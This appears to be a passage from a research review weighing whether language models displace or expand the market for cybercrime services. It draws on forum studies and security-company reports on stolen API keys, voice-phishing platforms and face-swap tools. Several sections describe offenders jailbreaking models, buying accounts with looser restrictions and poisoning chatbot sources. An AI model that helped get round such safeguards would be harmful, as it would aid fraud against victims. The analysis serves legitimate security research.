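The final step in Garg and Dev's argument is that the market concentrates because customers go to whoever has the most reliable product. They note that this assumes buyers know as much about quality as sellers do. In a market for lemons, buyers know less, so a better product may not win. It is also unclear why models would favour large groups, since a small group can buy the same subscription. Parts of the trade were already concentrated. According to the expert workshop in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the top eight initial access brokers account for 80% of all listings.

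In the "Stand-Alone Complex", the more extreme of the two scenarios from Hughes and colleagues, one person runs a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", a package of software agents that does the work now split between a group and its suppliers. Somebody might sell such a package on a forum as a source of passive income. Prestige would move back to the skilled individual, though the skill would now be in managing AI systems, and the remaining administrative work would need less skill than it does today.

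Hughes and colleagues call the scenario entirely hypothetical and "not intended as a prediction". They treat it as the upper bound of what they think could happen and use it to look for early signs of large-scale automation. Even then, they expect some human labour to remain, because improvised tools break and offenders have to keep adapting to the police, technology companies and each other. The person running the box would still need servers, infected machines and ways of taking payment.

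Trend Micro researchers Hilt and McArdle expect a move from "Cybercrime-as-a-Service" to "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick", in which agents carry out an operation from the first search for victims to the final payment. They built a prototype that sorts the data stolen in ransomware attacks, picks out valuable targets and drafts extortion emails, work that used to take people weeks. The prototype makes displacement believable for that kind of work, but it doesn't show that an agent can handle hosting or launder the money. Trend Micro sells defences against such attacks.

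There is little sign of the box so far. Hughes and colleagues saw only "glimmers" of it up to the middle of 2026, mostly among people who already ran large numbers of automated accounts and websites to make money from advertising. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, similarly reports that offenders use AI to speed up routine tasks and have not taken up fully autonomous systems as expected. Reported cases of people working alone with a model don't necessarily show that models have displaced paid services, since a lone operator may still rent much of what he uses.

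The forecasters don't expect the trade to end even if the agents arrive. Hilt and McArdle predict marketplaces for criminal agents in the medium term. Somebody would have to build those agents and keep them working as defences change, and would presumably charge for it, much as crypter sellers do now.

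## The case that models expand the trade in services

People who expect models to expand the trade in cybercrime services point out that sellers already advertise much of this work. They expect newcomers to buy whatever a model can't do for them, and offenders to pay for access to a capable model or to someone who can make it useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fraudsters each spend $1,000 a month on services, including $300 on translation and scripts. If they all use a model for translation and scripts instead, sellers lose $30,000 a month. But the model also makes fraud possible for people who could not have written a convincing message in the victim's language. Each newcomer still has to buy the other $700 of services, so 43 newcomers would make up the loss. With 100 newcomers, sellers' total monthly revenue would rise from $100,000 to $140,000, although translators and scriptwriters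 would lose all of this business. Newcomers add to revenue even if they fail, since someone who buys stolen bank logins and can't empty an account has still paid for the logins. But he will probably not buy many more, so sellers who depend on unsuccessful buyers need a steady supply of new ones.

The security company SOCRadar describes a marketplace that caters to this kind of customer. Its main product is an AI calling bot that phones targets, impersonates legitimate services and passes on the login details the targets give away. The same website sells lists of potential victims and stolen bank logins, and runs an escrow system. Anyone who buys the bot is likely to use these too, because they also need people to call and accounts worth breaking into.

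Okta, a company that sells login security, quotes a United Nations report from April 2025 that describes a surge of specialised providers, including sellers of AI tools. Rapid7 also expects more people to take part, because AI lets a wider range of offenders do work that used to need more time, skill or outside support. But the trade sells outside support, so this could also be an argument for displacement. The case for expansion depends on newcomers needing enough other things from the trade, and on models creating new things to sell.

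### Stolen accounts and discounted access

Few offenders try to build their own models. According to ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, they face the same high costs and unreliable results as everyone else, so they look for better access to existing models. Other offenders sell them that access.

Some sellers steal access to AI models. The malware that collects passwords also picks up API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines a collection of such data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which somebody released for free on Telegram in August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. Okta reports AI-related tokens on most of the machines, but only because it counts Google and Microsoft tokens, which also open email and the companies' other services. It found 561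 Anthropic tokens on 404 machines (7%), and 164 of the tokens were still valid. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for AI services.

Sellers have tools that search this kind of data for AI logins. They offer round-the-clock support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*. Victims can face large bills. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organisation whose charges reached nearly $1 million before it noticed. These sums are based on official prices, and whoever sold the access would have earned far less.

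Other sellers collect the free credits that cloud companies give to new customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that pools accounts holding such credits, sends its customers' requests through them and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 customers, 872 of them active. A similar service also had fewer than 1,000 customers. Discounts of 70 to 90% are common. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found a reseller charging $0.053 per million input tokens for an open-weight model whose developer charges $1.12.

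Some buyers pay extra for accounts that refuse fewer requests. AI companies give vetted security teams accounts with looser restrictions, and forum members who heard about them asked how to get one. ReliaQuest watched a seller advertise these accounts at $140 and raise the price in stages to $600, citing high demand. Another member said he had already paid $500 for one. The expansion view predicts rising prices where sellers are scarce, but these increases come from one seller, who had a reason to exaggerate demand and whose claims ReliaQuest could not fully verify.

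If OpenAI or Anthropic cut its prices, some of the resellers' customers should therefore go back to paying the company directly, because a discounted account would save them less. But if the company released a more capable model with tighter restrictions, a way around them would be worth more, since much of the demand for resold access comes from uses the company doesn't allow.

Criminals can also use stolen keys to run other tools. Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering a program that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. The seller supplies no model, so customers bring stolen keys and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings across 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. If such programs work, they will raise demand for stolen keys, and Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys for this purpose.

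### Who buys resold access, and what they get

Many customers of these resellers have nothing to do with cybercrime. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to people in China, for example, and Okta thinks Chinese-language resellers outnumber the English-language criminal ones and operate on a much larger scale. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial sellers through the code of academic papers and found that 187 papers had used them. A researcher who buys cheap access to finish a paper may be breaking the provider's terms but isn't an offender buying a cybercrime service. The size of the resale market is therefore a poor measure of how much models have added to the cybercrime trade.

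The quality is uneven too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the sellers, and 11 failed a check that they were the models advertised. Four of the 17 sellers had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, that gap could be due to chance. For identical requests, five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did, and at least one charged its customers for the extra tokens.

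The sellers in Wu and colleagues' test publish their prices and accept credit cards or PayPal. Sellers on criminal forums are unlikely to be more honest than these. Okta's researchers contacted one who offered an account on an AI video service for $40 and turned out to have a history of defrauding customers.

A large discount can still make a purchase worth the risk of being cheated. If official access costs $100 and a reseller charges $20, the buyer saves money as long as more than one purchase in five works, ignoring the time he wastes on the others. This may explain how the market survives so much cheating. Advertised prices are also a poor guide to what sellers earn, because much of the money may go to people who deliver nothing.

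### Voices, faces and identity checks

Voice phishing, in which a scammer talks a victim into giving up passwords or codes, used to need people who could hold a convincing conversation. In April 2026 researchers found a platform called ATHR that can operate without them. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* reports that ATHR sends emails containing only a phone number, and that victims who call the number reach either a human operator or an AI agent with a script. ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10% of what the customer steals, according to Doppel's *There's a $4,000 Vishing Platform You Need to Know About* (2026).

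ATHR is evidence for displacement as well as expansion. A fraudster who rents it no longer needs to pay callers, so their trade shrinks, but he now pays the platform, which takes a commission and so earns more when he steals more. The platform would have nothing to sell if customers could build their own version from an ordinary subscription, and another phishing kit suggests that some might be close to doing so. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the kit's voice module runs on four commercial AI services, three from OpenAI and one from the voice company ElevenLabs. Anyone can buy these services, so the kit's customers are paying for somebody to connect them and keep them working together.

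Face-swapping software follows the same pattern. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* investigates Haotian AI, a Chinese program that replaces the user's face during live video calls. A reporter who tried a copy saw his own face moving on someone else's body. According to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, a summary of the investigation, the program is probably based on free tools, and its real value lies in the technical support. Haotian AI's makers have taken in more than $4 million.

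TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024) found sellers charging from $10 for a fake image to $500 for a minute of fake video. In 2026 ReliaQuest saw face-swap software advertised for $800, which is less than two minutes of video would have cost at the 2024 rate. Reusable software may well be taking customers from people who make one video at a time. On Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian marketplace where sellers offered scammers goods and services such as stolen data and money laundering, face-changing packages cost $200 to $1,900, according to Frank on Fraud's *Pig Butchering Soars 40% As Scammers Turn To AI*.

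Sellers also offer to get past the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers, typically a photograph of the person with an official document. In 2024 some already guaranteed success with particular exchanges. Rapid7 lists forged documents, fake selfies and complete packages for opening an account, and notes that offenders use such accounts to launder money. On the expansion view, these packages are a new service. But an account in an invented name does part of a money mule's job, so the sellers may also be taking business from people who recruit mules. If mules are as scarce as Florêncio and Herley thought, replacing them would matter more than any fall in the price of a phishing email.

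Most of these products generate images or sound, and a language model is at most one component. Strong sales of face-swapping software would show that offenders pay for AI, but not that language models bring sellers more business. Voice agents are better evidence, because a language model generates what the caller says.

### Hiring people who can put AI to work

Since January 2026, Sophos researchers have seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who can make AI useful to others. Several recruiters already known for hiring coders, blockchain developers and people skilled at deceiving victims have begun seeking prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* explains this as the usual pattern of the trade, in which people sell their skills to people who lack them.

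ReliaQuest found similar requests. One, for help building an AI call centre, drew many offers. Other buyers wanted face-swapping tools or people who could connect models to existing software. One seller who claimed two years' experience with AI charged between $1,500 and more than $8,000 for a complete system. ReliaQuest expects most offenders to choose something cheaper, such as a lightly customised mainstream or open-weight model.

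Teutloff and colleagues found that lawful freelancing moved in the same direction after ChatGPT's release, which makes the underground reports easier to believe. However, Sophos gives no count of the advertisements, so the rise could be from two a month to four or from 20 to 200. Some recruiters may also be hiring a prompt engineer in place of an ordinary coder, which would change the job title without adding a job. Forum members worry that there will be less work.

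Rapid7 lists prompt packs, which are collections of ready-made instructions for models, among the goods on offer. Sellers probably can't charge much for them for long, because they are easy to copy and Sophos found experienced users sharing their templates freely. People who download "skills", which are packages that add an ability to an AI agent, also risk installing malware. Bitsight saw forum members discussing a campaign in which about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories spread malware, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or similar add-ons.

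### Payments that investigators can trace

Payments are better evidence of trade than advertisements, which show what people hope to sell. Many scammers pay their suppliers in cryptocurrency, so those transactions are public. Investigators identify each seller's addresses and add up the payments they received. Chainalysis (2025) did this for sellers on Huione Guarantee in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. One seller advertised a face-changing service for $200 and received several payments of that amount, so at least some of the advertisements led to sales.

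Chainalysis found that the revenue of AI sellers on the marketplace grew by 1,900% between 2021 and 2024. It is unclear from its wording whether this is the total or the annual rate, but The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) gives it as a compound annual rate. At that annual rate, revenue would have multiplied by 20 each year, or by 8,000 over three years. All sellers of scam technology together took at least $375.9 million in 2024, so based on that figure, AI sellers would have started from no more than about $47,000. If 1,900% is the total, revenue grew by about 170% a year. High percentage growth is easy to achieve from a very small base, and the base year, 2021, came before ChatGPT.

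AI sellers were also a minor part of the marketplace. Chainalysis counted 2,345 transfers in 2024 between scammers and four kinds of supplier, and AI sellers were among the least active. Scammers paid mainly for social media services.

In the same report, Chainalysis tested the timing of payments in five large "pig butchering" scams, in which a fraudster befriends the victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. When payments to AI sellers rose, the scams' income rose two to 11 days later, and payments to AI sellers rose again 20 to 27 days after that. Chainalysis reads this as a cycle in which scammers buy software, use it and reinvest the proceeds. But fraudsters usually spend weeks winning a victim's trust, so money that arrives three days after a purchase, as it did in one case, probably came from a victim they were already deceiving. The two lags also add up to about a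 month (22 to 38 days), so any business that pays its suppliers monthly and has a monthly rhythm in its income could produce the same pattern.

### Do AI tools make scams bigger?

Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gave a United States Senate committee figures from Chainalysis, where she heads research on cyber threats. Scams with traceable payments to Chinese AI sellers took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. The scams that paid AI sellers also had a higher median daily income, $4,838 compared with $518, and received about 35 payments a day instead of four. Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers to manage more victims at once and to be more persuasive.

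The comparison can't separate that explanation from a simpler one, that bigger scams buy more of everything. Her testimony gives good reason to suspect the simpler one is right. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times more "effective" in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more so. The accounts themselves are very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238. A large organisation buys accounts in bulk because it has staff to use them, and it may buy face-swapping software for the same reason.

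The way Chainalysis sorts the scams could also widen the gap. A scam that moves more money leaves more transactions to trace, so investigators have more chances to link it to a seller. A small scam that bought from an AI seller only once could easily end up in the group with no known link.

Another bias runs in the opposite direction. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which her data cannot capture. The group without a traceable link therefore includes scams that use AI, and if AI raises takings, including them makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. A fairer test would follow each scam before and after its first purchase of AI tools and compare it with a scam of similar size that didn't buy any.

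If AI makes scams bigger, it should also raise demand for phishing kits, bulk accounts and money laundering, because larger scam operations buy those too. If operations that were already large are the ones buying AI, then AI sellers have gained customers, but we can't infer that other sellers' sales have changed. The testimony supports the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Whether the trade as a whole has grown

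Much of the remaining evidence for expansion comes from counting how often people mention AI. HSToday's *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report Highlights Rise in Agentic AI Cybercrime* reports that Flashpoint found a 1,500% surge in AI-related illicit activity, which the article links to a sharp rise in discussion. Bitsight, which followed 16 forums from February to August 2026, measured a rise of 45%. The two companies presumably covered different periods and sources, but the gap shows how much the results depend on what is counted. Bitsight also found that mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%. It attributes part of the ransomware decline to police action and moves to private channels. Some of the growth in AI mentions may come from the same people switching topics. Okta and Chainalysis, like other security companies, also sell protection against the threats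 they report on.

AI adds little to some products that are marketed with it. Sophos found a seller advertising a new version of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate security-testing program that criminals have long used. The additions included a connection to Claude, which Sophos considers mostly branding and convenience. The connection doesn't increase the trade if customers would have bought the program anyway. Other tools in the same study are free to download, so nobody earns anything from them directly.

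New goods are appearing on the market. In March 2026 a forum member with a good reputation announced a platform for trading stolen corporate data, which supposedly uses machine learning to discard useless files and sort the rest. Buyers could pay for only the part they want instead of the whole collection. Sophos did not check whether the platform works. If it does, data that used to be too much trouble to read would become worth selling, and more people would have a reason to steal it.

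Stolen AI logins might also add to sales without replacing anything. They come from the same infected computers as stolen bank logins, so a thief can sell the same data to one buyer who wants bank accounts and another who wants Claude, at almost no extra cost. But offenders have limited budgets, and one who buys an AI account may buy less of the other stolen data.

Chainalysis found that fraud shops, which sell stolen card details and personal data, took in $220.1 million in 2024, less than half of their 2023 total. Revenue fell partly because American and Dutch authorities had closed a payment processor that hundreds of the shops used. To make up that loss on their own, AI sellers would have needed well over half of the $375.9 million that all scam-technology sellers are known to have received in 2024. That seems unlikely, because AI sellers were involved in so few of the transfers on Huione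 Guarantee.

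## The case that models change little

Both of the previous arguments assume that offenders lacked skills a language model can supply. Garg and Dev think criminal groups buy services because they lack skills, and people who expect the trade to grow think a lack of skills keeps newcomers out. Hughes and colleagues doubt that most offenders lacked skill, at least in programming. Working scripts were already free or cheap. The hard parts were logistics, avoiding detection and cashing out, and a model that writes code helps less with those.

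### Why code was rarely the obstacle

On some cybercrime forums, the author of a new script sells it while it works well, and it circulates for free once it has lost much of its effect. Members admire programming skill, but success depends more on administration and on finding a way to make money. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes cybercrime as an industry that hands its tedious maintenance to low-paid contractors. At a London conference in 2026, Collier said that most of the coding in cybercrime is the administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs (Computer Weekly, *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*).

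Outsiders may overrate the technical side of cybercrime because of how people report it. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is described as sophisticated, however ordinary it was, and that the people involved have incentives to describe it that way. A company that has lost its customers' data, for instance, looks less careless if the attacker was highly skilled.

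This is mostly a claim that s is small in the formula s(σ − η). Suppose a fraud costs $1,000 to run, of which $20 pays for code. A model that did all the coding for free would make the fraud only 2% cheaper. If η is 1.5, as in the second invented case, the number of frauds would rise by about 3%, and so would demand for hosting and cash-out. The trade as a whole could therefore change little even though hired coders would lose all their business.

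The argument is also weaker for text than for code. A ready-made script works in any country, but a message has to be in the victim's language. Hughes and colleagues accept that better translation could help sellers and fraudsters find workers, customers and victims abroad, because language is currently a major reason the markets are separate.

### How a cybercrime grows, in six stages

The idea of looking for the obstacle comes from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, who treat people starting a new kind of cybercrime as entrepreneurs. They ask what made the crime possible, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits it. Applied to phishing for bank passwords, the six stages look roughly like this:

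| Stage | In phishing for bank passwords | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Customers bank online and use email | Little directly, though companies that adopt AI may become new targets |
| Barriers to entry | A newcomer needs a fake login page and a way to send messages | Write the page and the message |
| Ways to grow | Fraudsters rent kits and bulk email services | Produce more versions, in more languages |
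| Bottlenecks | Thieves run short of money mules | Little, except perhaps help with recruiting |
| Defenders | Filters look for text and pages they have met before | Vary the text so that filters recognise less of it |
| Saturation | Too many fraudsters chase too few careless customers | Bring this point closer |

A model makes the most difference when it acts on the stage that limits the crime. If Florêncio and Herley are right, phishing is limited by the supply of money mules, so a cheaper login page makes little difference. Historians of technology call the part of a system that lags behind and holds back the rest a "reverse salient", and Hughes and colleagues used the idea to look for what was blocking each use of AI.

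Offenders also lack investors. Security researchers at Cambridge point out on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares to the public, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall. The risk of arrest and the pull of well-paid legitimate jobs make new ideas even scarcer. These limits explain why offenders don't train large models of their own. They explain less well why offenders wouldn't make good use of somebody else's, since a subscription costs less than many of the services they already rent.

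The framework doesn't reveal in advance which stage is holding up a particular crime, so somebody has to go and look.

### What the researchers read

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of posts copied from underground forums, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the whole thread if any post matched, then removed threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, some of which probably have little to do with AI, because words like "model" have other uses. The whole archive contains 100 million posts, a figure that the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* and an announcement from the University of Strathclyde both give as the number analysed.

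The revised version of the paper extends the collection to 10 July 2026 and 175,290 threads. The extension added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Interest in AI certainly grew in those months, but the archive may also have taken in more material, so we can't tell from the increase by how much.

There were too many threads to read, so the researchers began with a topic model, which groups threads by similar content. It produced 122 topics for the period up to December 2025, and the researchers identified 11 as being about AI. These topics never contained more than 100 threads a month. However, the model leaves out threads that don't fit a group, and it left out 43.7% of the threads in six forum sections devoted to AI. The topic counts are therefore better for comparing months than for measuring how much people talk about AI.

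They also read 3,203 threads by hand. They sampled 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across topics. The other 2,603 were selected by gpt-oss-20b, a language model that OpenAI released for download. One of the researchers later read more than 20,000 further discussions. For 2026 they read another 575 threads.

The language model gave each of the 97,895 threads one of five labels, and it labelled 95,292 of them, or 97.3%, as "other". The remaining four labels were all about vibe coding and "vibe hacking", so a thread about writing romance scams with ChatGPT would also belong under "other". The figure therefore doesn't show that offenders hardly talk about AI, or that AI has made no difference to 97.3% of them. It also comes from the model's own labelling, and when the researchers read the threads the model had picked out, roughly 80% were relevant.

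The finer labels were almost always wrong. For example, the program marked 106 threads as describing how vibe coding had helped someone past a barrier, a count that could be used to argue that models rarely help beginners. The researchers drew no conclusions from these labels and used the program only to choose what to read. They don't report how many relevant threads it missed, but the random samples contained uses of AI that it never found and that were far more common than those it selected.

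### What skilled coders and novices got out of it

Up to the end of 2025, the people who benefited most from coding with a model already knew how to program. They broke an ordinary job into steps and asked for help with each. One forum member spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email, none of which did quite what he wanted, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Hughes and colleagues generally expect ready-made tools to work better than a model, and this case is an exception. But they found that most of the success stories came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies.

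They found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new vulnerability, meaningfully improve malicious code, or make remote-control malware harder to detect. They also found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. When one member posted a method for reworking an old crypter with a model, another replied that if this was the future of malware, an analyst could do a day's work in an hour.

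Novices did worse. Several experienced members explained that a beginner can't tell which part of the code has broken, so can't ask the model to fix it. At the conference, Collier described aspiring offenders who reported excitedly on their experiments with ChatGPT and Claude, though most lacked the basic skills to use them for crime.

Forum posts are poor evidence of how much time anyone saved, because people misjudge their own productivity. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers believed AI tools were speeding them up but took 19% longer with them. This is a reason to distrust enthusiastic posts, but it is weak evidence about the tools people were using a year later.

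### Search spam, bots and romance fraud

Offenders used models much more in schemes that had little to do with hacking, some of them closer to a nuisance than a crime. One old scheme is to build websites, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. From 2024, people who did this complained that their income was falling because many users now asked a chatbot instead or read the AI summary at the top of Google's results. They responded by using language models to fill more sites with more articles. Others sold e-books that ChatGPT had largely written, and such small schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Most of the work still needed a person to edit the text and keep the sites from looking like spam.

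The researchers saw the clearest technical benefit in bots, the automated accounts that post on social media. Platforms catch bots by looking for repeated patterns, and a model can vary what each account writes. Operators had been disguising their bots for years and could add models to their existing methods. Some had also begun planting material on sites that chatbots draw on, to try to influence what the chatbots tell people. One member claimed to own more than 30% of the sources behind a chatbot's answers on one narrow subject, though he had not yet gained any visitors from it.

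Romance fraudsters used models to talk to more victims at once, or to make a few conversations more convincing with cloned voices and generated pictures. One member, who sold content with a deepfaked face, said he bought a computer once he had money to invest, then software, and eventually answered messages with a cloned voice in real time. Few others seem to have done so well. When members discussed an AI-generated influencer that was supposedly making money, one predicted that if 5,000 of them copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

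Romance fraudsters also complained about AI. They thought some potential victims now turned to chatbots for company, and that the rest had become more suspicious that they might be talking to one. Some concluded that a real person was now worth more, and advised others to advertise that they were human and charge extra.

### Saturation and "vibercrime"

Saturation happens when so many people do the same thing that each earns less from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each run one spam website and share $50,000 a month in advertising money, so each earns $500. Models then let everyone run ten sites with the same effort. If the advertising money stays the same, each site earns $50, and everyone still earns $500 but has ten times as many sites to maintain. Anyone who kept only one site would earn about $50, so everyone has a reason to expand. If chatbots also draw away 40%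 of the advertising money, each operator's income falls to $300.

Saturation lowers η in the formula, because cheaper offences lead to few extra successful ones if there are no more victims or advertising money left. This is a real difficulty for the view that models expand the trade, but saturation limits offenders' income more than it limits what they buy. In the example, the companies that host the sites have ten times as many to host. Hughes and colleagues noticed something similar among bot operators, who since January 2026 have talked much more about phone farms (collections of real phones that software controls) and residential proxies (services that send traffic through ordinary home connections). Operators need both to get past the platforms' checks on which device is behind an account. The people who rent them out could be gaining customers even while bot operators earn no more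 than before.

In "vibercrime", the milder of the researchers' two scenarios, coding assistants lower the skill barrier but the structure of the trade stays the same. The market fills with poor products, which would also be a kind of saturation. The researchers meant the name to sound slightly ridiculous because much cybercrime is second-rate.

Up to the end of 2025, they found less change than even the vibercrime scenario predicts. Skilled people saved some time, as the scenario predicts, but the skill barrier had hardly moved. They therefore suggest that even worrying about the vibercriminal may overstate the change.

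### What changed in January 2026

Hughes and colleagues report 2026 separately because forum members' use of language models had changed by early that year. As improved versions of Anthropic's Claude spread through the software industry, large numbers of forum members adopted them for vibe coding. Much as before, they mostly used Claude for the general programming that an illegal business needs, but doing so had become normal.

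Skilled people still got most of the rewards. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and there were many more complaints about "technical debt", the growing cost of maintaining hastily written code. A typical thread began with a member announcing a finished project and ended with him complaining that nobody would pay for it. Some people who lived partly on fraud were also doing low-paid manual work to get by. The researchers describe AI-assisted coding as a new baseline that everyone has and that gives nobody much of an advantage.

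This is closer to vibercrime than anything the researchers had found before. There were more projects of doubtful quality and reports of falling prices for software work. The best-known summary of the study is therefore out of date. The universities' announcements cover the period to the end of 2025, when Collier's advice to industry was "don't panic yet" and Thomas thought experiments had not led to a step-change in what offenders could do. The revised paper keeps the advice and still finds no evidence up to mid-2026 of major disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime, but it no longer describes adoption of coding tools as slight.

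### How far safeguards hold offenders back

The study gives a more favourable account of safeguards than its authors seem to have expected, and they call it possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper. In 2023 and 2024, members often got mainstream models to answer forbidden questions. From late 2024 they became frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted its models less than the American companies did. Others turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. Those models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers.

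A safeguard that people can get round may still limit crime. Someone who wants one answer can spend an evening looking for a jailbreak, but someone who runs a business on jailbroken answers has to find a new method every week and keep customers happy in between. Hughes and colleagues compare this to police action against illegal services, which makes the trade more expensive and keeps it smaller even though the services reappear soon after each raid.

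The crypter trade suggests a different outcome, however, because its customers pay for constant renewal. Safeguards that change every week could likewise create customers for somebody who keeps up with them. There are already signs of this, such as the seller who kept raising his price for accounts with looser restrictions. In 2023 a forum member also charged $1 each for fake nude images of women, with a discount for bulk orders. The researchers conclude that safeguards had kept at least some people from making such images themselves, and suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well safeguards work. Stronger safeguards should raise the price, and a mainstream product that makes the images freely should push it towards zero.

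Safeguards matter less for ordinary programming. Collier told the conference that many offenders can get what they need from Claude without a jailbreak. The limit on open-weight models may not last either. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working, so each better open-weight model reduces the advantage of the protected ones.

### What open forums can miss

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, the larger criminal organisations, or people who have moved to Telegram and Discord. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the most professional fraud with fake voices and video happens out of their sight. People who catch offenders have reported more of it. According to a 2025 report summarised in Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, criminals' use of AI was still at an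 early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime.

An offender who has found a profitable use for a model has good reason not to tell his rivals. Researchers can sometimes learn about such uses from private records. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompts that Cisco collected from offenders' computers. Researchers can find work in these logs that offenders wouldn't post on a forum, but they can't tell from a prompt whether its author has stopped buying a service.

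In reply to the objection that successful users keep quiet, the researchers argue that when something works in cybercrime, somebody soon sells it, adapts it or writes a guide to it. Sellers would also be eager to advertise real gains from AI, because the subject attracts so much attention. So even if the best users said nothing, a secondary market in tools and services should have appeared on the forums. The researchers looked for one and found almost nothing for setting up servers, running networks of infected machines or cashing out.

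This is a good argument about products that are hard to make, because buyers have to get them from somebody. It is much weaker if a mainstream model can do the task. When members asked for AI bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the legitimate companies' own agents, and no market developed. The lack of a secondary market could mean that models aren't useful for a task, or that they are so useful that nobody needs a seller. People who expect models to displace services would predict the second.

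The researchers also interpret silence in two ways. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which they take as a sign that the methods had started to work and people no longer needed to talk about them. They take the little discussion of AI in other kinds of cybercrime as a sign that it had little success there. The two interpretations can be consistent, because the article writers shared successes before they went quiet. But a method that spread first through private groups would not produce an early burst of discussion on an open forum.

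Since then a secondary market has begun to appear. The revised study notes that members now advertise and ask for AI "skills". *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes offenders sharing prompts, tools and access to models to expand existing kinds of fraud. Pogorelec reports that talk of AI agents rose by 67% on the forums that Bitsight monitors, and Sophos found a developer running competitions with $50 prizes for AI utilities that members made and shared. The prizes don't suggest that much money is involved, and security companies have an interest in finding such activity. Still, by the test that Hughes and colleagues proposed, the evidence for little change is weaker than it was at the end of 2025.

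They are also wary of laboratory evidence, because what experienced researchers can do with good equipment may never become practical for ordinary offenders. That has been true of many elaborate attacks, but it may be less true of agents, which do more of the work themselves. At the conference where Collier spoke, Adam Beaumont of the UK's AI Security Institute described a model that had carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first search to full control. The institute estimated that a skilled professional would need 20 hours to do the same. Such a tool requires less of its user than the coding assistants of 2025 did, but the user would still have to turn control of the network into money.

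Hughes and colleagues suspect that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may come through the legitimate economy. Forum members increasingly worry about losing their day jobs in IT. If companies lay off many programmers, some may look for work in cybercrime, and the trade would gain skilled sellers even if its customers had no use for AI.

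## What buyers of cybercrime services pay for

Laid-off programmers would find customers in cybercrime only if offenders pay a lot for code. The three answers also disagree about how much offenders pay for it. A model that writes code can replace a seller's whole business if his customers pay for code. If they pay mainly for something else, such as a server or a supply of stolen passwords, the model affects only a small part of the price.

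Sellers don't publish a breakdown of their prices, but researchers have estimated what offenders bought on criminal marketplaces before language models existed, and security companies have since collected asking prices. How a seller charges is also good evidence of what the customer is getting.

### What offenders bought before language models

Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, studied eight anonymous online marketplaces from 2011 to 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These sites mostly sold drugs, so the researchers trained a program to pick out the cybercrime listings and sort them by type. Because they had no sales records, they counted each customer review as one sale at that day's price, which gives a low estimate because one review can cover several purchases.

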